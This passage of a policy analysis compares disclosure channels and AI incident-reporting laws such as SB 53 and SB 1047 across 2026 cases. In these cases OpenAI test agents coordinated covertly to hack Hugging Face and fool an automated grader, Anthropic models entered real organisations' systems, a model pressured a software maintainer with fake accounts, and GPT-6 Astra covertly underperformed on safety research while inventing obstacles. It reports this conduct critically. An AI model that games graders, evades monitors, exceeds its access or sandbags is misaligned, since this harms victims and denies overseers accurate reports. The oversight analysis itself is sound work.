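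That is a sensible limit. A witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that his firm blocks almost 31 billion events a day, and an office that received a report of every attempted intrusion would learn very little. But a narrow category for models that break into other people's systems would avoid this problem, since such break-ins were still rare enough in 2026 to make national news. Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition requires a company to work out whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it has to report, although officials need the report to help them decide those questions. They suggest that companies send a simple notice first and the details later.

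Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have added little in July. A report needs only a few basic facts and a short description, less than OpenAI put in its blog post. If the company discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

An earlier report would have been more useful. If the law had covered the compromise that staff found on 5 July, officials would have heard by 8 July under a 72-hour deadline like those in New York and Illinois. That was three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, officials might not have heard until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because Cal OES cannot order a company to stop a test.

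Congress may repeat the problem. On 23 July, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reporting of incidents that cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and of models that hide their actions from monitoring. But this duty would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it probably wouldn't cover the breach.

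### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

The text the legislature passed mostly supports him. It required developers to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of one, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The listed incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July breach fits both descriptions. The text did not require that anyone be hurt or that the model deceive anyone, and it made no exception for evaluations.

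However, the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. This requirement is close to the hardest element to meet in SB 53's definition, and OpenAI could have made the same argument that the damage was limited. Wiener is probably right, but this is less certain than his statement suggests. OpenAI would have had one good argument against reporting under SB 1047, whereas it has several under SB 53.

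SB 1047 might also have applied to the compromise that staff discovered on 5 July, because agents had defeated an important control by then. The bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the agents' messages.

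Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Nine days after that exchange appeared, Newsom signed his September executive order. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026).

### Ten channels and one breach

The table compares what each channel showed about the breach with what it could have shown.

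| Channel | Did show | Could have shown | Could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | Nothing | Whether the agents had reached a particular person's data | Why the models attacked |
| Training-data summary | Nothing | Nothing useful | How the models had learned to behave |
| Model card or system card | Nothing about the event | How well GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, could hack | Anything about the unreleased model, which needed no card |
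| Evaluation report | That such models could hack and often cheated | That agents might cheat on this test | What was happening inside OpenAI |
| Internal-use summary | Unknown, because it is confidential | The warning signs of May and June | Anything to the public |
| Incident report | Unknown, because it is confidential; the state says none was due | A short official notice | The detailed causes |
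| Whistleblower | Unknown, because reports to the state are confidential | The decision in June to let the test continue | The full scale of the attack |
| Victim | That an AI agent had attacked, and what it did there | Little more | Which developer was responsible, or what it had known |
| Voluntary statement | Whose models were responsible and, later, what staff had seen | The warning signs, if OpenAI had published them earlier | Whether the account was complete |
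| Outside investigation | What the agents did and why | How OpenAI had responded, if the company had agreed | Events that left no reliable record |

**Privacy notices.** OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, so it had nothing to notify them about. Hugging Face promised to contact any affected parties directly, as required. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no comparable rule requiring a developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking. The duty to disclose therefore falls on the hacked company, even when the developer knows much more.

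**Training-data summaries.** According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board used a model that had been in training while earlier agents were already leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The model may have learned from that experience. Neither California's training-data law nor the EU's template requires companies to report such events, and both apply to models that people outside the company can use.

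**Model cards.** The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. A system card for it could describe the product that customers use, but OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards in the test.

**Evaluation reports.** Researchers had published warnings about both abilities involved in the breach. METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as Arnold and Llerena recall, and the UK's AISI had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting better at long, complex cyber operations. An official who had read both findings could have foreseen a breach like this one, but not when it would happen or at which company.

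The final test score could also have misled readers if OpenAI had published it alone, because it could have reflected cheating rather than skill. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. METR believes they could have submitted those answers successfully, because the grader did not run the check they thought might catch them.

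**Internal-use summaries.** If OpenAI kept to the default quarterly schedule, its April to June summary to California would have been a natural place to mention the May messages and the June alert, provided that it considered them relevant to catastrophic risk and counted a test as internal use. Snow told the hearing that his office "can receive" these summaries and expected them to help it identify patterns of risk. He did not say what they contained. His remark that the state had relied on voluntary disclosures suggests that the summaries had not prepared it for the breach, but outsiders cannot check this.

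**Incident reports.** After the July incidents, Snow's office briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties. Its first annual summary of incident reports may show whether any company reported an incident in 2026, but it probably won't name the company.

**Whistleblowers.** The people who saw the signs in May, and those who advised on 27 June against stopping the test, knew things that nobody outside OpenAI could have known. None of the published investigations relies on a whistleblower's report. The New York Times reported earlier concerns among staff, which suggests that some knew enough to worry. But SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and in June, messages between agents may have seemed too minor to count as either.

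The victim, Hugging Face, recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and could describe how the intrusion developed. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. But a victim can reveal an attack only if it notices it. Hugging Face is a technology company that used AI to detect the attack, and a small business with no security staff might have missed it.

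**Voluntary statements.** OpenAI made its announcement a day after finding the link, well within the states' ordinary deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days. Only OpenAI could provide some of the facts. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed open questions, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether the test environment was secure enough. By the end of August, the company had answered many of them in far more detail than SB 53 requires.

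But OpenAI chose when to release each fact, and it left some out. Mission Local reported that in early September, Reuters connected the company to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena also warn that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that provide information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

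Outside investigators can check a company's account if the company lets them see the evidence. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth.

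The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. METR instead concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions more carefully might therefore not stop agents from attacking the grading system.

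OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. The agents' earlier messages in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine:

- how well the company's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach had extended;
- how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another.

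The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the transcripts. The company first supplied about 285, then another 1,196, some of them duplicates, after METR questioned how complete the data were. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

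Another weakness was that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had to leave much of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that these agents had made mistakes and that it had probably not caught all of them.

METR also said it worried that a report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. It said this worry had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces this pressure. A legal right of access would remove most of it, because the company could not refuse the next investigation.

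John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, had told the Assembly hearing that the company's review was "not a mark your own homework exercise". That was true of the models' behaviour, which METR and Redwood examined themselves, but less true of the company's behaviour. Although OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, the published account of what staff knew in May and June, and why they let the tests continue, is OpenAI's own. Calvin told Mission Local that what the company knew, and when, was still an open question.

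The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so it could reach documents that METR agreed not to examine. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success. The public may not see what Bonta obtains unless he publishes his findings or takes the company to court.

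### Anthropic's incidents and the UK test

One disclosure can lead to others. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. Kyla Guru of Anthropic explained at the August hearing that the models had not escaped. The organisations they entered had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

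By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, it concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. SB 53's deception category therefore fits them even less well than it fits the Hugging Face breach, although the victims were real organisations each time. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the law might not have applied to it whatever it did.

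A government tester disclosed the UK case. AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

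This report is useful to an overseer because AISI could repeat the event under different conditions, which neither a victim nor a reader of a system card can do. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the incident, since the model deceived the maintainer rather than its developer. The law also didn't require AISI to report it, because AISI is not a developer.

Outside testers have had other incidents with OpenAI's models. In a statement about these incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it and its testing partners identify riskier tests, agree on their scope and decide on internet access. A published test score would not normally reveal these details.

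### Hidden underperformance and broken cryptography

The breaches had victims who might notice them, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reported a problem that no outsider was likely to see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving AI capabilities. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's automated monitors had mostly missed this.

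This case comes closest of all to the ordinary meaning of a model deceiving its developer, but it is unclear whether SB 53 covers it. Doing poor work and hiding the fact may not count as subverting "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI could dispute whether the behaviour shows an increase in catastrophic risk. However, staff first noticed it during real work, so the exception for evaluations would not cover everything they saw. Any report OpenAI made to California is confidential, and the public knows about the case only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

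Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries in cryptography before telling the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

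Nothing had gone wrong in this case, so it was not a critical safety incident under any reading of SB 53. It was still strong evidence of what unreleased models could do, and full publication might have helped attackers. Telling governments first, and having a second agency confirm the findings, gave the public some assurance without revealing the method. Outsiders cannot judge how soon the companies told the government or whether the danger is as limited as the companies say. The arrangement also depended on the companies being willing to come forward.

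### Incidents that nobody can count

These few cases are not a representative sample, because they became public when a victim noticed, a journalist investigated, or a developer or tester decided to publish. Incidents that had no obvious victim, or that happened at companies that publish little, are probably missing more often. In July KQED cautioned that silence from developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean they had avoided similar incidents. Within weeks Meta disclosed a break-in, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

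The confidential channels may also have worked better than they appear to. If a report to California or an employee's complaint led a company to fix a problem before it caused harm, there might be no public incident to study.

Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives both the number of incidents and the number of logs searched. It found three incidents in about 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. The true rate could be higher if the review missed any, and it applies only to one company's cybersecurity tests. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI's investigators went through billions of agent actions, but he gave no comparable rate.
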